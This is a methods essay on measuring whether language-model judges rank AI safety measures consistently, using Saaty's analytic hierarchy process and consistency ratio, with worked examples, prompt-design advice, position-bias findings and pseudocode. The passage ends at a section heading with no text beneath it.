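# Testing whether AI judges rank safety priorities consistently, using Saaty's consistency ratio

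## Pairwise rankings, transitivity and Saaty's check

The consistency ratio measures how far a set of pairwise judgements ("this matters three times as much as that") contradict one another. The mathematician Thomas Saaty devised it in the 1970s as part of the analytic hierarchy process (AHP), a method that turns such judgements into weights to help people make complicated decisions. People now ask large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to make the same kind of judgement. The ratio can be calculated in the same way for a model, but its meaning is less clear because the method assumes a judge with settled weights.

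Suppose someone asks a model to compare five AI safety measures, two at a time:

- pre-deployment evaluations, which test a new model for dangerous abilities before its release;
- security of model weights, meaning protection against theft of the files of numbers that make up a trained model;
- interpretability research, which tries to work out what happens inside a model when it produces an answer;
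- incident reporting, where companies notify a regulator or each other when something goes wrong;
- public transparency reports, where companies publish what they know about their models' risks.

The model puts evaluations above security, and security above interpretability. Then, on the remaining pair of those three, it puts interpretability above evaluations.

No ranking can agree with all three answers. Dropping the last answer gives the order evaluations, security, interpretability. Dropping the first puts security at the top and evaluations at the bottom, and dropping the second puts interpretability at the top. Counting wins doesn't settle the order either. If the model also picks each of these three over incident reporting and over transparency reports, all three have won three comparisons out of four. The tie then has to be broken some other way, perhaps by a line of code that sorts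 alphabetically, and if there is money for only one measure, the tie-break determines which one is funded.

Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) raise this problem in *Can LLMs Rank?* for rankings of people rather than policies. They had models decide which homeless households should get housing first and which emergency patients a doctor should see first. A person's place in such a ranking depends partly on how the model's contradictions happen to be resolved, and they point out that this can be unfair even when the usual group fairness statistics look fine.

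Reading the model's explanations is not much of a safeguard against inconsistent rankings. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a model choosing among three military targets. Striking the first would make civilians watch soldiers die, striking the second would wreck an ally's tanks, and striking the third would destroy a religious site. The model judges the first worse than the second, the second worse than the third, and the third worse than the first, and gives a morally respectable reason each time. Yet no set of wrongness scores for the three targets fits these judgments. Someone who reads the answers one by one will miss the inconsistency because it appears only when they are compared.

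### Why ask about pairs at all

An LLM judge is a large language model used to compare or grade options. Most work on LLM judges concerns grading other models' output. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which a strong model ranks answers to open-ended questions that have no answer key. According to *ELSPR* (2025), these systems mostly use pairwise comparison.

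Pokharel and colleagues explain that when a model ranks a whole list at once, its output shifts with the order of the items, the length of the list and the framing of the prompt. Asking about two items at a time is simpler and keeps the prompt short, and there are well-studied ways of combining the answers. *Aligning with Human Judgement* (2024), an early argument for pairs over direct scoring, adds that pairs make calibration easier. Nobody knows in advance how a model's marks out of ten should be spread, but when pairs are presented in random order, the option shown first should win about half the time, so a systematic preference for either position is easy to spot.

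Comparing items in pairs takes more questions. Five measures make ten pairs, and thirty make 435. Sorting methods ask fewer questions by assuming transitivity, the rule that if A ranks above B and B above C, then A ranks above C. If evaluations beat security and security beats interpretability, a sorting program would infer the third result without asking, so it would miss the circle in the example above. A consistency check therefore needs all ten answers, including the ones that look redundant.

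Pairwise questions can reveal inconsistency because they allow a model's answers to contradict each other. If the model gave each measure a score instead, the scores could not run in a circle, since numbers come in an order, so the absence of circles would be no evidence that the model has a coherent view. This is a reason to use pairwise questions despite the objection that they create the problem they are supposed to detect. That objection has some support, since *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found intransitivity in pairwise ranking that some other scoring methods largely avoided.

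### From answers to weights

*A Scaling Method for Priorities in Hierarchical Structures* (Saaty, 1977) set out the mathematics of AHP. According to *Hierarchies and Priorities*, the first chapter of Saaty's book on the method, the theory began with a contingency planning problem in 1972. A larger application in Sudan later produced a set of priorities and an investment plan for development projects. The full process splits a decision into levels (a goal, the criteria that bear on it, the options) and compares the items within each level. Testing a judge on five safety measures requires only one level.

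For each pair, the judge says which item matters more and how strongly, on a scale from 1 to 9:

| Number | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | The two are equally important |
| 3 | One is weakly more important than the other |
| 5 | Strongly more important |
| 7 | Very strongly, or demonstrably, more important |
| 9 | Absolutely more important |

The even numbers are for compromises between neighbouring grades. The scale stops at 9 because psychologists found that people get confused when they compare more than seven things at once, give or take two. This limit may not apply to language models. Saaty also tried 25 other scales on problems with known answers, and on the whole the 1 to 9 scale came closest.

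The answers go into a comparison matrix, a table whose entry a_ij records how many times more important option i is than option j. The reverse comparison is automatic: a_ji = 1/a_ij. Here is the matrix for a judge whose weights for three of the measures are exactly 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1:

| | Evaluations | Security | Interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Evaluations** | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| **Security** | 1/2 | 1 | 3 |
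| **Interpretability** | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1 |

Every column is a multiple of 0.6, 0.3, 0.1, so any one column is enough to recover the weights. Real answers are usually less consistent, and different columns give different weights. AHP therefore uses the matrix's principal eigenvector, the weights w that satisfy Aw = λmax·w, where A is the matrix and λmax is its largest eigenvalue. This priority vector is a kind of compromise among all the answers.

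If the judge were perfectly consistent, four well-chosen comparisons would be enough to fix the weights of five measures. The method uses ten. The other six make it possible to check the judge's consistency, because its answers to them may conflict with its answers to the first four.

All of this depends on Saaty's assumption that each answer estimates a ratio of true weights, multiplied by an error: a_ij = (w_i/w_j) × ε_ij, where ε_ij equals 1 if the judge gets that ratio exactly right. In one demonstration, the question was how much farther one city is from Philadelphia than another, for six cities. The resulting weight for Cairo was 0.263 against a true share of 0.278, and for Tokyo 0.397 against 0.361, which is pretty close for guesses from air-travel experience. But those distances existed independently of the guesses. There is no similar record of the importance of incident reporting,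 so any weights behind a judge's answers to that question must be the judge's own.

*Hierarchies and Priorities* also assumes that preferences are deterministic rather than probabilistic, and that they do not depend on factors outside the problem. These are strong assumptions for a language model, which may give different answers to the same question on different runs. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) suggests that a model's contradictions may come from several coherent orderings at work together. If so, there would be no single set of weights against which to define its errors.

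### Order and strength

Transitivity concerns only the order of the options. AHP asks for something stronger, cardinal consistency, which requires the sizes of the judgements to agree as well: a_ij × a_jk = a_ik. Say a judge makes evaluations twice as important as security, and security three times as important as interpretability. The remaining comparison, evaluations against interpretability, could come out in several ways:

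| Evaluations against interpretability | Transitive? | Cardinally consistent? |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | No: 2 × 3 is 6 |
| 1/2 | No: the answers form a circle | No |

The table has no row for a judge who is cardinally consistent but intransitive, because that combination is impossible. Cardinal consistency requires the third number to equal the product of the first two, so if both of those are above 1, the third must be too.

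The middle row is the confusing one. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026), which uses a model's pairwise answers to weight the criteria in a grading rubric, contains an extreme case of it. The model only picks the more important criterion in each pair, and the method records every answer as the same fixed ratio. If the ratio is 3, a model that ranks three criteria in perfect order gives 3, 3 and 3, but cardinal consistency requires 3, 3 and 9. Every orderly trio therefore counts as inconsistent. This is less serious than a circle, which has no right order to preserve, because the eigenvector still puts transitive judgements in the right order.

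The consistency ratio is based on the stronger, cardinal condition. It compares a matrix's overall departure from that condition with the average for matrices filled in at random. By convention, a ratio of up to 0.10 is acceptable. The 3, 3, 3 trio has a ratio of about 0.12, so it fails even though it contains no circle.

Some recent work on language models treats the two conditions as the same. *Doc2AHP* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a ratio above 0.1 as a failure of the transitivity axiom. *CritLens* (2026), a tool that helps people make decisions from reviews, reports many ratios above the limit and concludes that the model's comparisons "lack transitive consistency". Neither conclusion follows from the ratio alone, and testing whether a model ranks safety measures in a circle requires checking its comparisons for circles directly.

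Saaty expected human judges to break both conditions. In his 1977 paper, he wrote that people's preferences "remain inconsistent and intransitive" despite their best efforts, and compared them to sports teams, where the first can lose to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. Because people have to make decisions anyway, he measured inconsistency and allowed a limited amount of it.

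Consistency also doesn't make a judgement correct. Saaty calls it necessary but not sufficient, and warns that improving it does not bring an answer closer to reality. *Evaluating the Societal Impact of AI* (2025) asked academics to compare six challenges that AI poses to society. One respondent filled every cell with a 1, because neglecting any of the six could be dangerous, and got a perfect ratio of 0.000. That may be a thoughtful position, but a language model that answered "equal" to everything out of evasiveness would get the same score. Accuracy and consistency can even move in opposite directions. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, letting the judge reason in writing before it compared two answers made it more accurate but also more intransitive.

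### What is borrowed and what is new

The scale, the matrix and the ratio all come from Saaty unchanged, and others have already applied them to language models. Wu and colleagues review several projects that used models as "virtual experts", including simulated panels on cybersecurity. *LLM-Assisted AHP for Explainable Cyber Range Evaluation* (2025) uses a model in place of a pool of human experts, whose time is expensive, to weigh ten criteria for judging cybersecurity training environments, and requires a consistency ratio below 0.10. *Structured Multi-Criteria Evaluation of Large Language Models with Fuzzy Analytic Hierarchy Process* (2026) uses a "fuzzy" variant of AHP, which allows for imprecise comparisons, to grade model output.

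*Trustworthiness evaluation of Large language models using multi-criteria decision making* also considers safety, but it uses human experts' judgements to rank the models. Safety is one of its five criteria, alongside fairness, robustness, integrity and explainability.

Other studies test whether models' choices are transitive, without using Saaty's ratio. Wasson and colleagues do this for moral values, and Pokharel and colleagues for the allocation of housing and medical attention. Both record which option the model chose, or how probable the choice was, but don't ask the model how many times more important one option is than another.

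No published study appears to have computed the consistency ratio for a language model's ranking of AI safety measures. The nearest precedent is *Evaluating the Societal Impact of AI*, which gave four chatbots and its human respondents the same matrix for comparing six challenges. These were data privacy and security, economic disruption, ethical considerations, limited resources and infrastructure, social and cultural resistance, and regulation and governance. ChatGPT, Perplexity and DedaAI all had ratios below 0.05, while Gemini was slightly over the limit at 0.123. The 38 people in the final analysis averaged 0.093, even after the study had dropped six others for gross inconsistency, so three of the four chatbots were more consistent than the human average.

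Some of those challenges clearly bear on safety, but a ranking of problems doesn't settle which remedy to fund first. Someone might think regulation is the gravest challenge and still spend the next dollar on securing model weights. The chatbots ranked regulation and governance last of the six challenges, while the humans ranked it third. The study reports only one matrix for each chatbot, so it doesn't show whether a second run, or the same questions with the options swapped, would have produced the same ranking.

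## Choosing the options and asking the questions

A consistency ratio is calculated from a judge's answers, which depend on how the questions are asked. A vague question can make a steady judge look inconsistent. Some designs can also make a worthless judge look perfectly consistent, which is worse because people are less likely to investigate a good score.

### The options

Five to nine options is a sensible range. Three options form only one trio that a judge could rank in a circle (A over B, B over C, C over A), so passing is weak evidence of consistency. Seven options form 35 trios. Beyond nine, the number of questions grows quickly.

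The options should sit at one level of generality. If the list contains both "AI regulation" and "incident reporting", a judge may rate regulation higher simply because it includes incident reporting. The prompt in *Not All Criteria Matter* has a rule that ranks vague umbrella items below specific ones, but a tester who writes the list can leave umbrella items out. The options should also be roughly similar in importance, because the scale stops at 9. A judge that rates securing model weights as fifty times as important as redesigning a safety website cannot give an accurate answer on that scale.

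Each option also needs a one-sentence definition. "Transparency" might mean publishing risk assessments or publishing the model itself, and a model could interpret it one way when the alternative is security and another way when the alternative is incident reporting. Its answers might then form a circle only because it used one name for two different options. Wasson and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in their work on moral values. They relied on human raters to decide which value each short scenario violated, and didn't check whether the models would classify the scenarios the same way.

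### One stated criterion

"Which is more important?" is a bad question, because importance mixes several considerations. Suppose a judge has a clear and stable view of how three measures compare on the severity of the harm they prevent, on urgency and on cost:

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Severity** | Evaluations | Security | Incident reporting |
| **Urgency** | Security | Incident reporting | Evaluations |
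| **Cost** | Incident reporting | Evaluations | Security |

The judge compares the measures in pairs and picks the one that does better on more of the three considerations: severity, cost and urgency. Evaluations beat security on severity and cost, security beats incident reporting on severity and urgency, and incident reporting beats evaluations on urgency and cost, so the judge's preferences form a circle. This is Condorcet's voting paradox, in which majority preferences are circular even though each voter ranks the options consistently, with the considerations within one judgement taking the place of voters.

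A better question would be: "If each received an extra ten million dollars, which of these two measures would do more over the next two years to reduce the risk of an AI system causing mass deaths?" This wording fixes the funding, the period and the kind of harm. The judge may still shift between considerations from one pair to the next, but if it ranks A above B, B above C and C above A, the tester now has more reason to count that as inconsistency.

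Some decisions depend on severity, urgency and cost together, and AHP's levels are designed for them. The judge compares the measures on each consideration separately, then compares the three considerations with one another. This produces four matrices, each with its own consistency ratio.

### The form of the reply

The simplest reply names only the preferred option. It is easy to read and is enough to test transitivity. But it doesn't show how strongly the judge prefers that option, so a transitive trio can fail Saaty's check, as the 3, 3, 3 trio did.

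A number from 1 to 9 avoids that problem if the model uses the whole scale, which it may not. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), a judge that scored answers one at a time used only about 20 distinct values and gave 67% of pairs identical scores. *What Do Audio-Language Judges of Generated Music Listen For?* (2026) reports that when judges wrote down probabilities, the three most common values made up between 54% and 98% of the answers. Neither study used Saaty's scale, but if a judge answers 3 or 5 to nearly everything, some of the inconsistency in its matrix comes from rounding. Counting how often each number appears would help detect this.

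A third method uses the model's probabilities instead of its text. Before writing each token (a word or part of a word), a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If the tester labels the options 1 and 2, the probabilities of "1" and "2" as the first token show how strongly the model favours each option. The tester needs only one call to get both probabilities.

This method works less well than it used to, because companies have restricted access to the probabilities. According to Denney and DiGiuseppe (2026), in *JEV versus LLMs*, Anthropic doesn't report them. For GPT-6 Luna, a cheap commercial model, OpenAI reports at most five per position, and none when the model reasons before answering. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that GPT-6 Astra rejects requests for them. The available probabilities can also be uninformative. When Denney and DiGiuseppe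 asked which of two European parties was more right-wing, 74% of Luna's probabilities were below 0.01 or above 0.99, compared with 16% for Qwen3.8-27B, a model whose weights anyone can download. In practice, the method works best with downloadable models.

The probability that a model chooses one option over another also doesn't measure how strongly it prefers that option. A model might choose evaluations over security 99% of the time while rating the difference as slight. Converting those odds into a ratio would put 99 in the matrix, but Saaty's scale ends at 9.

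For most purposes, it is probably best to ask for a choice and a number in the same reply. Researchers can then use the choices to test transitivity and the numbers to calculate the consistency ratio.

### One pair at a time

Some projects, such as *CritLens*, have the model generate complete comparison matrices. This takes fewer queries than asking about each pair separately, but it lets the model make its answers agree. The model could choose a set of weights and fill in each cell by dividing one weight by another, and the consistency ratio would then measure its arithmetic. This may not matter to someone who only wants usable weights, but anyone testing whether the model's separate judgements are consistent should ask for them separately.

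Asking the questions one after another in a single conversation has a similar drawback, because the judge can still see its earlier answers. In the study of music judges, when judges wrote down the probability that a clip matched its description before rating it, three of the four smaller judges gave ratings that followed that probability more closely than the ratings they gave when asked in isolation. Their agreement with experts didn't improve.

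Separate prompts may also give better answers. When *Not All Criteria Matter* put all the pairs into one query, accuracy on one benchmark fell from 0.783 to 0.758.

People in AHP studies usually answer all the comparisons on one sheet and can look back at earlier answers, so giving a model each comparison in a separate prompt is a harder test. Comparing a model's consistency ratio fairly with a person's requires the same conditions for both.

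### Orders, wordings and samples

Position bias is a tendency to choose an option because of where it appears in the prompt. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested for it in 21 models that graded other models' answers, with reasoning switched off. They measured the bias as the difference between the first position's share of wins and one half. It ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, where one position won about 69% of the time. It was 0.083 for GPT-5.4 and 0.004 for Claude Opus 4.6.

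An average like this can be zero even when the judge often contradicts itself. If swapping the options moves ten verdicts towards the first position and ten towards the second, the average bias is zero, but the judge has contradicted itself twenty times. The reversal rate, which is the share of pairs on which the choice changes when the two options swap places, counts all twenty. Norman and colleagues measured this rate for 16 models grading answers to questions. The median was 9% on one benchmark and 17% on a harder one. Moral choices may be more sensitive to order, since Wasson and colleagues found that reversing the order changed the ranking, or the violations of transitivity, in 26 of 30 sets.

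The test has to measure position bias with its own options and reply format, rather than subtract a published figure, because even the direction of a model's bias can change with the task and the form of the reply. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) had GPT-5.4-mini compare school reading texts for ease of comprehension. It favoured the first text in 97% of the cases where its verdict changed with the order, but when it compared student essays, the figure was only 3%. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), GPT-5-mini favoured the first-listed answer by 15.8 percentage points when it restated its view in its own words, and the last-listed by 23.3 points when it had to reply yes or no.

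Asking each question in several wordings makes the result less likely to depend on one phrasing. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* used four wordings, two of which gave the model a role such as professional comedian, and labelled the options with random letters in case a model favoured the letter "A". Paraphrases must keep the same criterion, so "is more urgent" can't replace "would do more to reduce the risk".

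The effect of wording is less clear than the effect of order. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (Huang and Diggans, 2026) found that nine open-weight models' preferences over flights, restaurants and consumer products changed little when the wording or the order changed, and depended more on the model. Choices between restaurants may be more stable than choices between safety measures. Still, if the budget is tight, it seems reasonable to cut the number of paraphrases before the number of orders.

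Repeated samples show whether the model gives the same answer to an identical prompt. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) took ten samples per question from models whose probabilities weren't available. Ten is a workable starting point, though the number needed depends on how close the choices are.

Seven options make 7 × 6 / 2 = 21 pairs. Asking about each pair in both orders takes 42 prompts, and sampling each prompt ten times takes 420 calls.

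| Options | Pairs | Trios | Calls with 2 orders and 10 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 10 | 200 |
| 7 | 21 | 35 | 420 |
| 9 | 36 | 84 | 720 |

Using five paraphrases with ten samples each would raise the middle figure to 2,100. Taking two samples per paraphrase instead would keep it at 420, but would make it harder to tell variation between paraphrases from variation between samples of the same paraphrase.

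Cost is a poor reason to ask each question only once. In Denney and DiGiuseppe's tasks, GPT-6 Luna cost between 1.6 and 3.5 cents per thousand decisions at standard prices, so 420 short answers would cost less than two cents. Larger models cost more per token, and reasoning adds to the cost because a model may write hundreds or thousands of tokens before it answers. Even then, the expense is seldom an obstacle.

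### Ties and refusals

Some priorities are equally important, so the judge should be able to answer "equal". Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) prove in *BayesJudge* that forced choices can't show how often the judge was indifferent. Suppose the judge picks evaluations over security in 75% of forced choices. It may have had a preference every time. It may also have been indifferent 80% of the time, preferring evaluations in 15% of cases and security in 5%, and picked evaluations in three quarters of the cases where it was indifferent.

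Many designs don't distinguish a judge that answers "equal" in both orders from one whose choice flips with the order. *Not All Criteria Matter* enters both in the matrix as a 1. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) lets the judge answer "no preference", but picks the winner at random when the two orders give different answers. In a consistency check, random winners add contradictions that the judge didn't make, and entering a flipped choice as a 1 treats the judge as indifferent when it never said so. Even an "equal" in both orders needs interpretation. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) points out that a tie between answers of moderately different quality means the judge has lost the ability to tell them apart. The safest course is to keep the raw answers and record for each pair whether the judge picked the same winner both times, answered "equal"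 both times, answered "equal" once, or picked opposite winners.

Refusals should be recorded as a separate category. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* reports that models often decline to choose in difficult ethical cases or say they are choosing at random, and it discarded replies that didn't name one of the two options. Discarding refusals is fine when they are rare and spread evenly across pairs. But if a model refuses nine times out of ten on one pair, that cell of the matrix is based on a single answer. Entering refusals as 1s would be worse, because a 1 means the model rated the two measures equal, when it actually declined to compare them.

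Token probabilities can hide refusals altogether. A model might put 95% on "I", the start of "I can't choose", 4% on "1" and 1% on "2". Rescaling the last two to add up to 100% gives an 80% preference for the first option, even though the model was almost certain to refuse. Wasson and colleagues checked for this and found that the two labels had at least 98% of the probability on average in every model they used.

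### Why reciprocity needs its own test

AHP uses one judgment per pair and fills in the opposite cell by the rule a_ji = 1/a_ij, so the consistency ratio can't show whether a judge would break that rule if asked about the pair in reverse.

The two orders of a pair are different prompts to a language model, and the answers may not match. Asking both and comparing the answers tests for this. *Measuring the Inconsistency of Large Language Models in Preferential Ranking* (2024) did so for all n(n − 1) ordered pairs, comparing the half of the table above the diagonal with the half below. *Aligning with Logic* (2024) reports the share of pairs on which the verdict stays the same when the order is swapped. Subtracting that share from 1 gives the reversal rate.

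Numerical answers also show the size of the failure. Suppose the model calls evaluations 5 times as important as security when evaluations come first, and security 3 times as important as evaluations when security comes first. The product of the two numbers should be 1, but it is 15. If the first position inflates an option's relative importance by a constant factor, that factor is √15, or about 3.9. The underlying ratio of evaluations to security is then the geometric mean of the two estimates, 5 and 1/3, which is √(5 × 1/3), or about 1.3. Zhang and colleagues use the same reasoning for choice probabilities, and show that preference and position bias can't be separated with only one order.

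The tester should combine the two answers with the geometric mean, which keeps the ratios reciprocal. The ordinary average would give 2.67 for evaluations over security and 1.6 for security over evaluations, so each measure would be more important than the other. But the geometric mean hides any disagreement between the two answers, so the tester should compute the reversal rate before combining them.

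With repeated samples, the reversal rate should be the share of pairs whose majority choice changes with the order. A judge that picks evaluations 70% of the time in either order has no position bias, but one sample from each order would disagree 42% of the time.

### The judge that always picks the first option

A judge that ignores the content and always chooses whichever option comes first can still produce a perfectly transitive ranking. If the tester has a list of seven measures and asks about each pair once, with the measure higher on the list always given first, the first measure wins all six of its comparisons, the second wins five, and so on down to the last, which wins none, so the ranking is a copy of the list.

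Repeating the questions doesn't help, because the judge gives the same answers every time. Norman and colleagues make this point about reliability in general, and Qwen 3 8B comes close to illustrating it. It had the largest position bias of their 21 models, yet scored 0.992 out of 1 for agreement with itself on repeated runs.

Shuffling the order of each pair would show that the judge is failing, but not why. Its choices would be random, and about a quarter of the 35 trios would form circles (A over B, B over C, C over A). The tester would think the judge was confused, when it was actually following a very simple rule of choosing by position.

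Suppose the tester follows good practice by asking about every pair in both orders and recording disagreements as ties. The judge contradicts itself on all 21 pairs, so every cell of the matrix is 1. All seven measures get the same weight, 1/7, and the consistency ratio is 0, as it was for the academic who rated all six challenges equal. Numerical answers give the same result. If the judge always gives the first option a 5, the two orders produce 5 and 1/5, whose geometric mean is 1. Only the 100% reversal rate shows that the judge never compared anything, so a report should always give it alongside the ratio.

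Real judges can come fairly close to this. Brocai and Becker found that Gemma-3-4B, a small open-weight model, kept only 22% of its verdicts on the school reading texts when the order was swapped. Whenever its verdict changed, it had favoured the text shown first both times. With those disagreements counted as ties, 0.0% of its trios were circular.

Even so, Brocai and Becker found that Gemma's remaining verdicts produced a ranking that correlated at 0.68 with the human one, about as well as the ranking from GPT-5.4-nano, which kept 78% of its verdicts. This is because reversals cluster on close pairs, where a mistake does little damage to the ranking. Gemma kept 9% of its verdicts on the closest quarter of pairs and 46% on the most distant quarter. Across six models and two sets of texts, the overall reversal rate was not a statistically significant predictor of how well a judge matched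 the human ranking, but the reversal rate on distant pairs was a strong one.

A reversal is forgivable between two measures of nearly equal importance, but not between the top and bottom of the list. No human ranking of safety measures exists to show which pairs are far apart, so a tester can use the judge's own final weights instead and report reversals separately for neighbours and for distant pairs. This doesn't work for a judge that always picks the first option, because its weights are all equal and it has no distant pairs, but the tester can already identify that judge from its overall reversal rate.

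## Computing the consistency ratio

The calculation derives weights from the comparison matrix and measures how far the judge's answers depart from the ratios between those weights. It then divides this measure by its average for matrices filled in at random.

### From exact ratios to λmax

For the judge whose weights for evaluations, security and interpretability were exactly 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the evaluations row of the matrix is 1, 2, 6. Multiplying each entry by the weight of its column's option gives 1 × 0.6, 2 × 0.3 and 6 × 0.1. Each product equals 0.6, the weight of evaluations, so they add up to 3 × 0.6. The security row gives 0.3 three times, and the interpretability row gives 0.1 three times.

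This works for any number of options n. Each term in row i is (w_i/w_j) × w_j = w_i, so the row's n terms add up to n × w_i. In matrix notation, this is Aw = nw, where Aw means "do this multiplication and addition for every row".

With real answers, the products in a row differ. *Hierarchies and Priorities* (1980) treats them as scattered estimates of w_i and starts by setting w_i to their average. Unless the answers are perfectly consistent, no set of weights can satisfy that condition in every row at once. The equations can be solved if the multiplier is allowed to differ from n, which gives Aw = λmax·w. The weights w are then an eigenvector of the matrix, a list of numbers that the matrix rescales without changing their proportions, and the eigenvalue λmax is the factor by which it rescales them. Saaty (2013) explains in *On the Measurement of Intangibles* that, by a theorem of Perron,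 a matrix of positive numbers has exactly one such list whose entries are all positive and add up to 1, and that the eigenvalue for this list is the largest the matrix has.

λmax can't be smaller than n. To see why, take Saaty's error term ε_ij again, but measure it against the calculated weights instead of the judge's true ones: it is now the ratio the judge stated divided by the ratio those weights imply. Dividing row i of Aw = λmax·w by w_i shows that the ε values in each row add up to λmax. Adding all n rows together then gives

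n·λmax = n + the sum, over all pairs, of (ε_ij + 1/ε_ij).

The n on the right comes from the diagonal, where each option is compared with itself. Every other pair appears twice, once as ε and once as 1/ε. For any positive number y, y + 1/y is at least 2, because y + 1/y − 2 = (y − 1)²/y, which can't be negative. There are n(n − 1)/2 such pairs, so the right side is at least n + n(n − 1) = n². So λmax ≥ n, with equality only when every ε is 1, which is cardinal consistency.

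Saaty's consistency index measures the excess:

CI = (λmax − n)/(n − 1).

By the sum above, the CI is the average of ½(ε + 1/ε − 2) over all pairs. A pair has a value of 0.25 if its stated ratio is twice or half the implied one, and 0.67 if its stated ratio is three times the implied one. Saaty showed in 1977 that when the errors are small, their variance is roughly twice the CI.

Other indices penalise the same deviations differently. The geometric consistency index, for instance, uses the squares of their logarithms. A tester who reports several indices should check that they are really different, because some are proportional to each other. *A note on the proportionality between some consistency indices in the AHP* (Brunelli, Critch and Fedrizzi, 2010) proves this for two pairs of published indices, including the pair formed by the geometric index and an index built from trios.

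### Three options by hand

Suppose a judge rates evaluations 3 times as important as security, security 2 times as important as incident reporting, and evaluations 4 times as important as incident reporting. Given the first two ratings, a consistent judge would have answered 6 for the third, because 3 × 2 = 6.

| | Evaluations | Security | Incident reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Evaluations** | 1 | 3 | 4 |
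| **Security** | 1/3 | 1 | 2 |
| **Incident reporting** | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 |

For three options, a shortcut to the eigenvector is to take the cube root of the product of each row's entries, then divide each root by the sum of the roots. The row products are 12, 2/3 and 1/8, with cube roots of 2.289, 0.874 and 0.500. Dividing by their sum, 3.663, gives weights of 0.6250, 0.2385 and 0.1365. With more options, the shortcut (using the nth root) only approximates the eigenvector, and R. W. Saaty (not Thomas Saaty) warns in *The Analytic Hierarchy Process* (1987) that it can rank options differently than the eigenvector does.

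λmax is the sum of the column totals, each multiplied by its column's weight. The totals are 1.583, 4.5 and 7, so λmax = 1.583 × 0.6250 + 4.5 × 0.2385 + 7 × 0.1365 ≈ 3.018. The CI is 0.018/2 ≈ 0.009. Saaty's random index for three options is 0.58, so the consistency ratio is 0.009/0.58 ≈ 0.016, well under 0.10.

The pairwise deviations give the same answer:

| Pair | Stated ratio | Ratio of weights | Stated ÷ implied |
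|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluations to security | 3 | 2.62 | 1.145 |
| Security to incident reporting | 2 | 1.75 | 1.145 |
| Evaluations to incident reporting | 4 | 4.58 | 0.874 |

The method treats the first two answers as about 14% too high and the last as about 13% too low. With three options, it always spreads the disagreement evenly like this, so it can't show which answer caused the disagreement. Identifying a single bad answer requires at least four options.

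If the judge reverses the last answer and rates incident reporting 4 times as important as evaluations, the three answers form a circle. The row products become 3/4, 2/3 and 2, λmax rises to about 4.23, the CI to 0.616 and the ratio to 1.06, which is slightly worse than the average for random answers. The weights are now 0.299 for evaluations, 0.287 for security and 0.414 for incident reporting, so changing one answer moves incident reporting from last place to first. Some circles score better than this, because the size of the numbers matters as much as their direction.

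### In code

For larger matrices, a program can start from equal weights, multiply them by the matrix, rescale them to add up to 1, and repeat until they stop changing. In the first example above, three rounds bring the weights within 0.0002 of their final values.

```
RI = {3: 0.58, 4: 0.90, 5: 1.12, 6: 1.24,
      7: 1.32, 8: 1.41, 9: 1.45}

function consistency_ratio(A):
    n = number of rows in A
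    w = list of n weights, each 1/n
    repeat:
        v = A × w
        lambda_max = sum of v        # w adds up to 1
        new_w = v / lambda_max
        change = largest difference between new_w and w
        w = new_w
    until change < 0.0000001
    CI = (lambda_max - n) / (n - 1)
    return w, lambda_max, CI, CI / RI[n]
```

The function needs a complete matrix with 1s on the diagonal and reciprocals in cells opposite each other across it. The matrix must cover at least three options, because two options give only one comparison, which can't be inconsistent with any other.

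### The random index

A CI of 0.616 is hard to interpret on its own, so Saaty's method compares it with the average CI of a judge that answers at random. To simulate such a judge, a program fills each cell above the diagonal with one of the 17 values on the scale (1/9, 1/8 and so on up to 1/2, then 1 to 9), each equally likely, puts the reciprocals below the diagonal, and calculates the CI. The random index is the average CI over many such matrices.

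Published values differ mainly because the samples differ in size. In 1977, Saaty used 50 matrices for each number of options. For *Hierarchies and Priorities*, colleagues at Oak Ridge National Laboratory generated 100 matrices of each size, and a second run at the Wharton School used 500 for sizes up to 11. *Incomplete pairwise comparison matrices and their applications* (Csató and Bozóki, 2026) gives values based on a million matrices.

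| Options | Saaty, 1977 | *Hierarchies and Priorities* | Csató and Bozóki |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.416 | 0.58 | not given |
| 4 | 0.851 | 0.90 | 0.884 |
| 5 | 1.115 | 1.12 | 1.109 |
| 6 | 1.150 | 1.24 | 1.249 |
| 7 | 1.345 | 1.32 | 1.341 |
| 8 | 1.334 | 1.41 | 1.404 |
| 9 | 1.315 | 1.45 | 1.451 |

The values in the 1977 column even fall between seven and nine options, because the samples were small. From four options up, the 1980 values are within 2% of the modern ones, so the choice matters only for a ratio almost exactly on the limit. But for three options, Saaty's value of 0.58 is about 10% too high. There are only 17³ = 4,913 possible three-option matrices, so the average can be calculated exactly, and it is 0.524. Using 0.58 makes every three-option ratio look slightly better than it should. With 0.524, the example above would score 0.017 instead of 0.016.

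A bigger problem arises when each cell combines several answers, because the random index is based on one answer per cell. With ten samples in each of two orders, each cell holds the geometric mean of 20 answers. Averaging pulls random answers towards 1, and a matrix of 1s is perfectly consistent. With 20 answers per cell, a judge that picks at random from the 17 values every time will have an average consistency ratio of about 0.04, whether there are three options or seven, which is low enough to pass easily.

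Two remedies seem reasonable. The tester can simulate a new random index, filling each cell of the simulated matrices with the geometric mean of 20 random answers, or can build a separate matrix from each run and report the spread of the ratios. The second is simpler, and the tester can still use Saaty's published random index values.

### Where 0.10 came from

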